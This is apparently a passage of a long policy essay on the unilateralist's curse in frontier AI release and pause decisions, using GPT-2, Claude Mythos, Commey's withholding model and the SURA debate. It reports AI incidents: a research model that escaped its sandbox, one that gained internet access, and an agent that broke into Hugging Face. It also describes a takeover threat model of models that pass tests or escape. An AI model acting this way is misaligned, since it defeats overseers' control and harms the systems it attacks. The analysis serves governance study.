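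Later jury experiments support a more modest conclusion. *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, which used larger juries and a stricter standard of reasonable doubt than earlier work, adds to evidence that people vote strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts. Most experiments tell participants explicitly how accurate their signals are, which is information people don't get in real life. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, withheld it, and their participants still seemed to vote strategically. This suggests that people don't need exact probabilities to see which way to correct, which eases some of the concern about how much knowledge the argument demands.

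The most direct evidence comes from eight experiments on the curse itself, with 1,518 participants, reported in *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024). Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, and others had members of the public play games for money. In each experiment, any group member could impose an event on everyone else, and all members had the same goal but different information. People usually imposed the event too often. They tended to go ahead when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more.

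Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, and sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. This reluctance reduced the excess of unilateral action when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. It differs from reasoning about being decisive because it comes from a fear of blame rather than from considering what the others' silence implies. It may also fail when many people can act, which is when it is most needed, since someone who is one of hundreds able to leak a secret may feel less responsible than someone who is one of three.

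One of the games shows how the two habits combine. A prize is in box A or box B, with equal probability. Each player sees a private signal pointing to one of the boxes and is told the probability that the signal is right. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation from 2025, approximates the results with simple formulas. With three players and one cent at stake, the average player insists on box B when the signal is at least 76% reliable, which is almost exactly the best threshold of 75%. The best threshold rises to about 90% for ten players and 97% for fifty, but the players' own threshold is still only 77% in a group of fifty. If all fifty used that threshold, they would open box B more than 90% of the times when the prize was in box A. With the best threshold, they would do so roughly 5% of the time.

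Raising the prize to a dollar raises the players' average bar by about four percentage points, to 80%. In Baldava's approximation, that makes a group of three slightly too cautious. For a group the size of the frontier labs, five to seven, the best bar would be 83% to 86%, so the average player would be only a little too bold. But players differ widely, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, and the boldest player matters most. In a group of seven with an average bar of 80%, the lowest bar is typically near 62%.

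## When one lab releases a model alone

Publishing a model's weights is the AI lab decision that best fits the unilateralist's curse. A lab that has trained a model can put the weights online without anyone's help or permission, just as one nation could release the aerosols alone. Strangers can start copying the weights at once. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such models come with "no undo button". They add that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open, because the two follow no common standard.

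Precautions taken before release give limited protection. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can *fine-tune* it (train it a little further) until it complies. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards this way by accident. Licences don't help much either. Meta's licence for its open-weight models forbade military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

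A lab can release a closed model's weights later, but it can't take them back once they are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this as a defining feature of the problem. They conclude that the thresholds for extra caution before a release should be lower for open models than for closed ones. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because three of the eight contributors work for Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, which has a strong interest in defending openness.

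Most frontier labs instead keep the weights and let users send requests to the lab's servers. The lab can then update its filters, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). One lab can still release a model without asking the others, so the curse applies, but in the milder form that Bostrom and colleagues describe for initiatives that somebody can undo.

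The most closed option is for a lab to keep a model for its own use. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, but it can still affect them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts how an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, in July 2026. OpenAI's investigation found that the main driver was one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards to test the model's hacking skills. Careful labs are also supposed to draw lessons from one another's restraint, which they can't do if they don't know which models other labs are using internally.

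### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. At first it published only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and other deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, 264 days after the announcement by Commey's count. OpenAI called this a staged release and used the intervals to look for signs of misuse.

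OpenAI could withhold GPT-2's weights, but it had already described the design and the kind of data it used, so anyone with enough computing power could build a copy. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, did so with computing time that Google gave to researchers for free, and in June he announced that he would publish his version on 1 July. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others, and explained why in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He was not very worried about GPT-2 itself, but he thought that somebody would one day build a dangerous model, and that labs needed to be able to hold it back without a stranger releasing a copy. His copy had also turned out to be weaker than the original.

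On 20 August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size model. It concluded that coordination was difficult but possible. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a copy with 1.5 billion parameters, which had taken about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed a large model to learn how to detect machine-written text. The first argument comes up again whenever a lab considers stopping.

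Most of the people who could have published the weights did not, but the weights came out anyway. If each of six groups independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all six do is only 53%. Leahy held back a model he had worked on and wanted to share, and his decision kept a full-sized copy off the internet for about two months at most.

It is much less clear that the Brown release did any harm. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Gokaslan and Cohen may have been right and OpenAI too cautious. The episode therefore shows half of the curse, that the most favourable judgement decides whether a model is released, but leaves open whether that judgement was mistaken.

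Several groups had a copy and kept it private. A careful newcomer deciding whether to publish could fairly have treated their silence as weak evidence about the danger of GPT-2 and more as a request to hold back. Some of the groups had been talking to OpenAI, and a group that holds back because OpenAI asked it to, or because it wants to support a norm, has not necessarily judged the model dangerous. Leahy's reasons were mostly of that kind.

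OpenAI planned to publish eventually, so the disagreement was about timing. The Brown release came 75 days before OpenAI's. The curse applies to dates as well as to yes-or-no decisions, because whoever releases first sets the date for everyone. Suppose six groups agree that a model should come out eventually, and each estimates the best date with a typical error of three months. If the errors follow a bell curve, the earliest of the six dates will on average be nearly four months too early.

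Persuasion worked on Leahy because he had announced his plan weeks ahead and was willing to listen. But he later co-founded EleutherAI, which began publishing its own large open-weight language models in 2021.

### Claude Mythos in 2026

Seven years after GPT-2, whose dangers were largely speculative, Anthropic held back a model whose dangerous ability it could demonstrate. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

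Anthropic gave the model to a group of launch partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and meant the restriction to give defenders time to prepare. Some outsiders agreed with the restriction, including the software developer Simon Willison in Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

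Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Anthropic was by then adding about 150 organisations. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted the speed of the change, since less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

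The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the June release withheld the ability that had caused the worry. Separate AI systems screen each request to Fable 5. If one detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that the filters also caught harmless requests. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal way past the filters and found none, although the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short trial. Only the security partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards.

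Anthropic could also reverse its decision to release Fable 5, because the model ran on servers the company controlled. It soon suspended access after the US government imposed export controls, and later restored it. A lab cannot suspend access this way once it has released a model's weights openly.

### How long a head start lasts

OpenAI had a model with hacking ability in the same range as Mythos within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, though the two were not necessarily equal. Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5.5 to 23 April, sixteen days after the announcement. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that both models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing.

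In early April, Anthropic was perhaps the only lab that could have released a model with such skills, so the unilateralist's curse did not yet apply, and the risk was the ordinary one that a single lab misjudges. After the first lab holds back its model, the danger of a unilateral release rises as other labs catch up.

The labs most likely to publish weights reach a given capability even later. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI trusts the attack simulations less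 than the short tasks because it has only a few simulations.

Other measurements differ somewhat. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its index of general capability since January 2026. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that draws on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. That difference is most likely because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests they have seen. If so, the shorter estimates understate how far behind open models are.

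A lag of six to seven months would have brought open models to the level of Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. That estimate is unreliable, because AISI warned that GLM-5.2's results can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump made in April. The Decoder reports that when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

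An open model can cause trouble without matching Mythos, though. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw is, and it protects only people who have installed it.

### Whom withholding delays

The value of a head start depends on whom the delay affects. Commey built a mathematical model of this in July 2026. In it, a lab already has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. If the lab withholds the AI model, *sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute. They may steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or wait for a rival's release. Defenders look for substitutes too, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software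 has fewer ways to get one.

The model is heavily simplified. Each group has a constant chance per unit of time, λ (lambda), of finding a substitute, and the groups search independently. A substitute is either good enough or useless. The lab sticks to the policy it announces. Commey scores each policy by its benefits minus its harms over time, and subtracts a one-off loss for any release that cannot be recalled.

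If the lab releases immediately, everyone has the model. If it withholds, a group still lacks a substitute after time t with probability e^(−λt). So what release adds to a group's expected capability at time t is

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates have adversaries finding a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43 years. One year on, release would have added 0.39q to the adversaries and 0.50q to the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, withholding it costs the defenders more. This is the main result, and it holds whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do.

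This does not yet justify release. *Opportunistic* attackers, who would misuse a freely available model but would never steal one, have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the full q. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so release still helps them more.

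Commey compares four policies: keeping the model on the lab's servers permanently, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publishing immediately with safeguards, and publishing immediately with almost none. With his baseline numbers, the head start does slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6%, the head start in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on how widely the assumptions vary. Permanent control is best in 7.7% of cases when the range is narrow and 32.3% when it is wide.

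The most practical part of the paper concerns when withholding buys useful time. A head start only helps if defenders have deployed their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the lab publishes. If defenders deploy at rate μ (mu), adversaries find substitutes at rate λ and the head start lasts for time τ (tau), the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline case, defenders need about five months on average, and a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. If adversaries found a substitute in six months on average, roughly the open-weight lag, the head start would succeed 55% of the time. If defenders needed two years and adversaries three months, the head start would succeed only 11% of the time, and making it permanent would barely help.

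For Project Glasswing, then, the number of fixes that people have installed is more informative than the 10,000 flaws found. Every lab that publishes a comparable model also raises λ for everyone else, so a single early release can use up the time that the other labs were trying to gain.

Commey acknowledges that nobody has measured the quantities his model needs, including how fast adversaries find substitutes and how many attackers a public release would newly enable. Two well-meaning labs could put defensible numbers into the same equations and reach opposite conclusions. The unilateralist's curse arises from this kind of disagreement, because the lab whose numbers most favour release is the one that publishes.

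### The case against delay

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from June 2026, argues that holding a model back from the public can itself be a mistake. It criticizes the gap between what labs use internally and what everyone else can see. A lab that withholds a model usually keeps using it, mainly to build the next one. Mythos had been in internal use since 24 February, fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5.

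The essay is mainly concerned that an AI system with its own goals, or a small group of people using AI, could take control. In both cases, the critical moment comes early, when a lab hands its research over to an AI system that then shapes the goals of its successors. A check at public release would come too late, because by then a model capable of a takeover may be able to pass the safety tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to stop it, or escape. A wide gap between internal and public models also leaves governments and the public reacting to systems that are months out of date, and leaves the best tools with a few people. The essay therefore recommends that labs not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

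The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, and that public models help competitors with their own AI research, which it considers plausibly the biggest downside of releasing them. Its argument also rests on a judgement that Mythos posed no significant risk of global catastrophe, and that releasing it soon after training would have been best. Anthropic had the same public facts but thought the fallout for economies and national security could be severe.

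The Hugging Face break-in also offers some support for openness. The company's security team had to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because the records contained real attack code and their safeguards classified the work as hacking. According to Commey, the team finished the job with GLM-5.2 running on its own machines. The model was useful in this case because of the same absence of control that worries AISI. This is a single case, however, and Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models while having a fallback ready.

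The argument about power seems to me to support hosted releases as well as open weights. A hosted release like Fable 5 lets the public see what a model can do and lets many people use it, and the lab can still withdraw it. But that control will not reassure anyone whose main fear is the lab itself. Tse and colleagues count the spread of power beyond a few countries and companies among the main benefits of open weights, and no hosted release can provide it to the same degree.

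Calling one option "release" and the other "holding back" makes the second sound like doing nothing. In the model of the curse, V is only the difference in value between the two, and it can be positive or negative. If the essay is right, Anthropic's restriction in April was the harmful step. But a lab that withholds an ability decides for everyone only until someone else can supply it, which for general users took a few weeks or months. Unlike a mistaken publication, a mistaken restriction ends on its own as rivals catch up.

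### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption of a shared goal fits the GPT-2 case fairly well. Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen had little to gain beyond reputation, and they and OpenAI were all arguing about what would be good for the public. The assumption fits the companies of 2026 less well. Commey points out that keeping a model on one's own servers protects subscription income, whether or not it makes anyone safer, and that giving a model away can undercut a competitor's product or establish a standard. Sincere people work at these companies, but commercial interests bias their estimates of the common good, and in an open-weight business the bias is towards publishing.

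The value of releasing open weights hardly depends on who releases them, because anyone can use the file once it is public, although default safeguards may still deter casual misuse. The value of releasing a hosted model does depend on the lab's safeguards. For example, releasing Fable 5 behind Anthropic's filters does not have the same value as releasing it behind weak ones. One lab's decision to hold back is therefore weak evidence about whether another lab with better safeguards should go ahead.

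The labs' errors are not independent, so five labs behave more like three independent ones. They use similar tests, and if those tests miss a danger, every lab may miss it. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian parliament that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The GPT-2 groups' decisions were also linked through their conversations with OpenAI.

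The bell curve also leaves out developers that release their models openly as a policy, rather than making a fresh estimate for each one. When such developers exist, the number of labs matters less than how good the most committed publisher's models are.

By publishing a model's weights, one lab can make it available to anyone with the hardware to run it. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which rules out most hobbyists but few governments. The most dangerous abilities have so far stayed out of public files mainly because the labs with the best models sell access to them, while the labs that publish their weights are some months behind. The lab most willing to publish still decides whether those abilities become public, but with a delay roughly equal to the lag measured by AISI and Epoch AI.

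## When one lab stops and the others go on

One lab can publish a model's weights even if every other lab would hold back, but it can't halt the others' work by stopping its own. If one of the five actors in the earlier example correctly judges an initiative to be harmful (V = −1) and holds back, there is still a 49.9% chance that at least one of the other four goes ahead. If the initiative is good (V = +1) and the lab wrongly holds back, its mistake will rarely matter, because the initiative fails only if all four others make the same mistake, which happens about 6 times in 10,000. If the lab had a veto, it would block the initiative in both cases.

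A lab that stops can hold back AI development on its own only while no other lab can take its place, as was perhaps true of Anthropic when it withheld Mythos. But leads are short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

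### What the others can learn from a pause

A lone pause can still change what rivals do, because it gives them evidence. Under the same bell curves as in the calculation of the best bar, a lab with an estimate of +1 expects the initiative to be worth 0.5. If it then learned an equally well-informed peer's exact estimate, it would average the two estimates and the prior expectation of zero. From a pause, it learns only that the peer's estimate was negative. Given the lab's own estimate, a negative peer estimate would average −0.82, and the average of 0, +1 and −0.82 is about 0.06. One honest pause therefore removes nearly all of the lab's reason to go ahead, and a second would lower the expected value to −0.21.

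Rivals can't be sure that a pause reflects a judgement about danger. A lab might stop because it has run short of computing power, wants to please a regulator or already had a gap in its schedule. The table shows what happens as reasons unrelated to danger become more likely. The last column assumes that V = −1 and that the other four labs take the pause into account but otherwise act on their own estimates.

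| Chance that the lab would have paused even if it judged the step good | Expected value for a rival with an estimate of +1 | Estimate a rival needs to go ahead | Chance that at least one of four goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06 | 0.84 | 12.5% |
| 25% | 0.28 | 0.42 | 27.7% |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.22 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 49.9% |

If the rivals fully believe the pause, it removes three quarters of the remaining danger. Four labs that believed a mistaken pause would miss a good initiative (V = +1) only 3.6% of the time. If a lab that sees no danger is as likely as not to pause anyway for unrelated reasons, most of the benefit is gone.

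Commercial motives are hard to rule out. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown can benefit the leader by preserving its lead. A lone pause should be more convincing than a call for everyone to slow down, because a leader that pauses alone gives up part of its lead.

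On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed *pretraining*, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. ABC News reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to ruin the company. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which could make a claim to have paused easier to check.

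A lab that pauses can publish the test results that worried it instead of only announcing its decision. Rivals can then judge the strength of the evidence for themselves, and the lab's motives matter less.

The same arithmetic can give the lab that stops a reason to reconsider. If it estimates the initiative's value at −1 and two equally informed rivals go ahead because they judge the initiative good, the lab should revise its expectation to +0.21. But that follows only if the rivals are acting on their view of the common good, and a rival may share the lab's fears but continue because it doesn't want to lose.

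### Agreeing about the danger and racing anyway

In the original argument, the value of an initiative doesn't depend on who else acts, but in a race it does. As an example, Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, says Anthropic might think there is about an 80% chance that things go well if it builds very powerful AI quickly, but only about 60% if a competitor does. In that case, stopping alone could make a good outcome less likely.

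Now suppose two labs each see themselves as the 80% lab and the other as the 60% lab. If both go on, each has an even chance of getting there first, so each puts the chance of a good outcome at 70%. Suppose they also agree that it would be 90% if both stopped for now. Each lab then sees these chances:

| | Rival stops | Rival goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab stops** | 90% | 60% |
| **This lab goes on** | 80% | 70% |

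Both labs would prefer to stop together. Yet each goes on if it expects the other to go on, because 70% is better than 60%. Neither has overestimated the value of going on, so sharing information wouldn't change the result. Each needs an assurance that the other will stop too. Even that assurance won't be enough if a lab would rather go on when its rival stops, perhaps because it wants the profits.

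Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a skill level and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its safety level, from 0 to 1, is the chance of avoiding disaster. A team counts its own safe success as 1, a disaster as 0 and a rival's safe success as 1 − e, where e is the degree of *enmity* between teams.

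When the teams know one another's skill, the leader can afford only as much safety as will keep the runner-up from cutting enough corners to overtake it. This works out as

safety of the winner = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

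In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, the danger disappears if the teams have no enmity, however many teams there are. In the unilateralist's curse, the actors have no enmity, and the danger comes entirely from their errors. Sharing judgements about an initiative can reduce the curse, but the danger in the race model grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, so sharing news of who is ahead can make a race worse.

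In the model, the effect of a lone pause depends on which team pauses. If the leader of five teams withdraws, the average risk stays at 67%, because the second team's lead over the third is typically no larger than the first team's lead over the second was. If the runner-up withdraws, the leader's margin roughly doubles and the risk falls to 37.5%. If a lower-ranked team withdraws, the risk doesn't change. The teams in the model are equally careful, but real labs are not, so losing an unusually careful leader could make things worse. Still, the calculation shows that a pause can reduce risk by relieving pressure on one particular rival, even if nobody learns anything from it.

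A pause may also frighten rivals into moving faster, as the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* implies. If a lab stops and announces that the technology is more dangerous than anyone thought, competitors may become more willing to deploy first, because each believes it is the safe one.

### Would somebody else build it anyway?

Labs often defend continuing by saying that a less careful lab would build the same thing anyway. This is the replaceability argument, which combines the claims that another lab will soon have the capability, that the other lab will handle it worse, and that stopping won't change what the other lab does.

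The first claim is the best supported, since OpenAI had a model comparable to Mythos within weeks. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to use for safety work at the critical moment. This forecast supports the view that others would replace Anthropic quickly, but it also weakens the case for continuing in order to build a lead.

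The second claim holds only if one lab is much more careful than the other. In the two-lab example, a permanent pause lowers the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points if the rival goes on and raises it by twenty if the rival stops, so it is worthwhile if the chance of bringing the rival to a stop is above one in three. If the careful lab's chance of a good outcome were 80% and the rival's 78%, a pause would be worthwhile at about one in twelve. CA23 lists the better behaviour of Anthropic's models, compared with OpenAI's, among the points in favour of its strategy. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A lab's opinion of its own carefulness is also an estimate, so if several labs are each deciding whether they are safe enough to go on, the ones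 that most overestimate their own carefulness are the most likely to continue.

*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the third claim. It questions whether policymakers would ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closed because its product might cause human extinction. Such a closure would be a very costly signal and hard to dismiss as marketing. Nobody has tried it, so the size of the effect is a guess. The post does identify a gap in the replaceability argument, whose proponents usually assume that the remaining labs and governments would carry on exactly as before.

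A lab that goes on can also change its rivals' behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices because recruits ask for them. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that in doing so Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race to be safe. If a lab claims that its example improves its rivals' safety, it can hardly assume that it has no effect on their speed.

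### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay

In July 2026, employees of frontier labs published an open letter on pacing frontier AI development. A letter doesn't stop work by itself, but lab employees have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, and they can express doubts that may not show in their employer's commercial decisions.

The first of three partial pauses by labs came the next month. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), the pause was for two weeks and covered some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier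 AI risk* (2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI says that the September pause did real harm to its competitive position.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* less than four weeks after OpenAI announced its pause in August, but he attributes his change of mind to two other things: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, and he told every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. The break-in seems to have influenced him more than OpenAI's decision to pause, which fits the point that publishing evidence persuades others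 better than announcing a conclusion.

Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was letting in outside evaluators. OpenAI, a rival, agreed almost immediately to make the same commitment, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the shift towards safety to have a downside but thought it worthwhile. Letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so OpenAI's response is encouraging evidence that labs will match each other's safety practices but weak evidence that they would match a pause.

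Anthropic's delay began in November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that pretraining would start in January at the earliest. Amodei said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which would continue if progress by January wasn't good enough. Yicai reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The delay may make Anthropic's next model safer even if no rival slows down.

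OpenAI responded within hours with a proposal, but announced no matching delay that day. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as wanting limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people, and OpenAI as calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

The six-week delay probably has a tiny effect on when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic delayed one training run while its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, that would delay the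 full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

None of this commits Anthropic to stop alone. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but that depends on Anthropic's own judgement, and an optimistic lab would reach that conclusion late.

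### The argument over stopping alone

*Against SURA*, by Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI and other subjects, started a public argument in November 2026 about whether a lab should stop even if others go on. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's three-part definition: labs that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue, their employees should quit whatever their role, and countries that take the danger seriously should restrict AI even if others don't.

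Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, and would settle for a pause among the most safety-minded companies. His objection concerns what happens if neither pause occurs. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Alexander thinks Plan A is unlikely to happen and that much of the hope for a good outcome lies in Plan C, in which the careful labs keep their lead without a global agreement, slow down when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and use that lead to make it safe. If they have already stopped and their best people have resigned, less careful labs will be ahead when AI becomes dangerous.

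Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports this with an argument about timing. Monitoring and delay are expensive, and a lab can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years, so a lab that pauses now gives up its lead when pausing does the least good. He thinks OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was silly, and he expects people to see a pause over the models of 2026 the same way. Mechanize sponsored the post, although Decker says his views are independent of the company.

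Decker's case is strong if a lab can save its lead for later. If Anthropic's lead will be less than a month when it matters, as CA23 expects, there may be little to save. He also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that AI is safe, so a pause until the problem is solved would never end. That is a good objection to an open-ended pause, but not to one with a fixed length or a different condition for resuming.

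Mowshowitz grants Alexander's strongest point, that Plan A may fail and the world should prepare for that failure. But he replies that individuals don't all have to follow the strategy that suits the world as a whole. Some can prepare for Plan C while others refuse to take part, and a few more resignations wouldn't wreck Plan C. Those resignations might help both plans by alerting the public and showing that the people closest to the technology are worried. He isn't sure whether the marginal effect on Plan C would be positive or negative, but he expects reasonable versions of SURA to do more good than harm. He also puts the burden of proof on those who continue, arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everybody needs a very good reason.

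In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the reasoning behind Plan C amounts in practice to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the AI race. The reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good ones and that we must therefore get there first. Buterin judges a rule by whether the world would be better if everyone followed it, and this one fails because every competitor can apply it to itself. He thinks the people around the frontier labs have come to trust a small coalition of their own when they should be seeking terms that a much larger group could accept.

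This objection fits the unilateralist's curse closely. In Buterin's account, Plan C ends with a careful lab releasing its AI at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. That is a branch point, and one lab would decide it under severe time pressure, based on its own estimate of its system's safety. If several labs were following Plan C, the one most confident in its work would release first. A mistaken pause by one lab would be much less dangerous.

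*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length a reply to Buterin in which Alexander compares SURA to unilateral surrender. Alexander hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask one country to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. Pace answers with cases in which the supposedly better side does the same harmful thing as its rival. In one, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one and the company's staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

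In Alexander's analogies, the main harm is that the worse side wins the contest, whereas in Pace's the contest can destroy everyone no matter who wins. Someone who thinks the careful lab has an 80% chance of a good outcome and its rivals 60% will find Alexander's analogies more apt, while someone who thinks all the labs are likely to fail will prefer Pace's.

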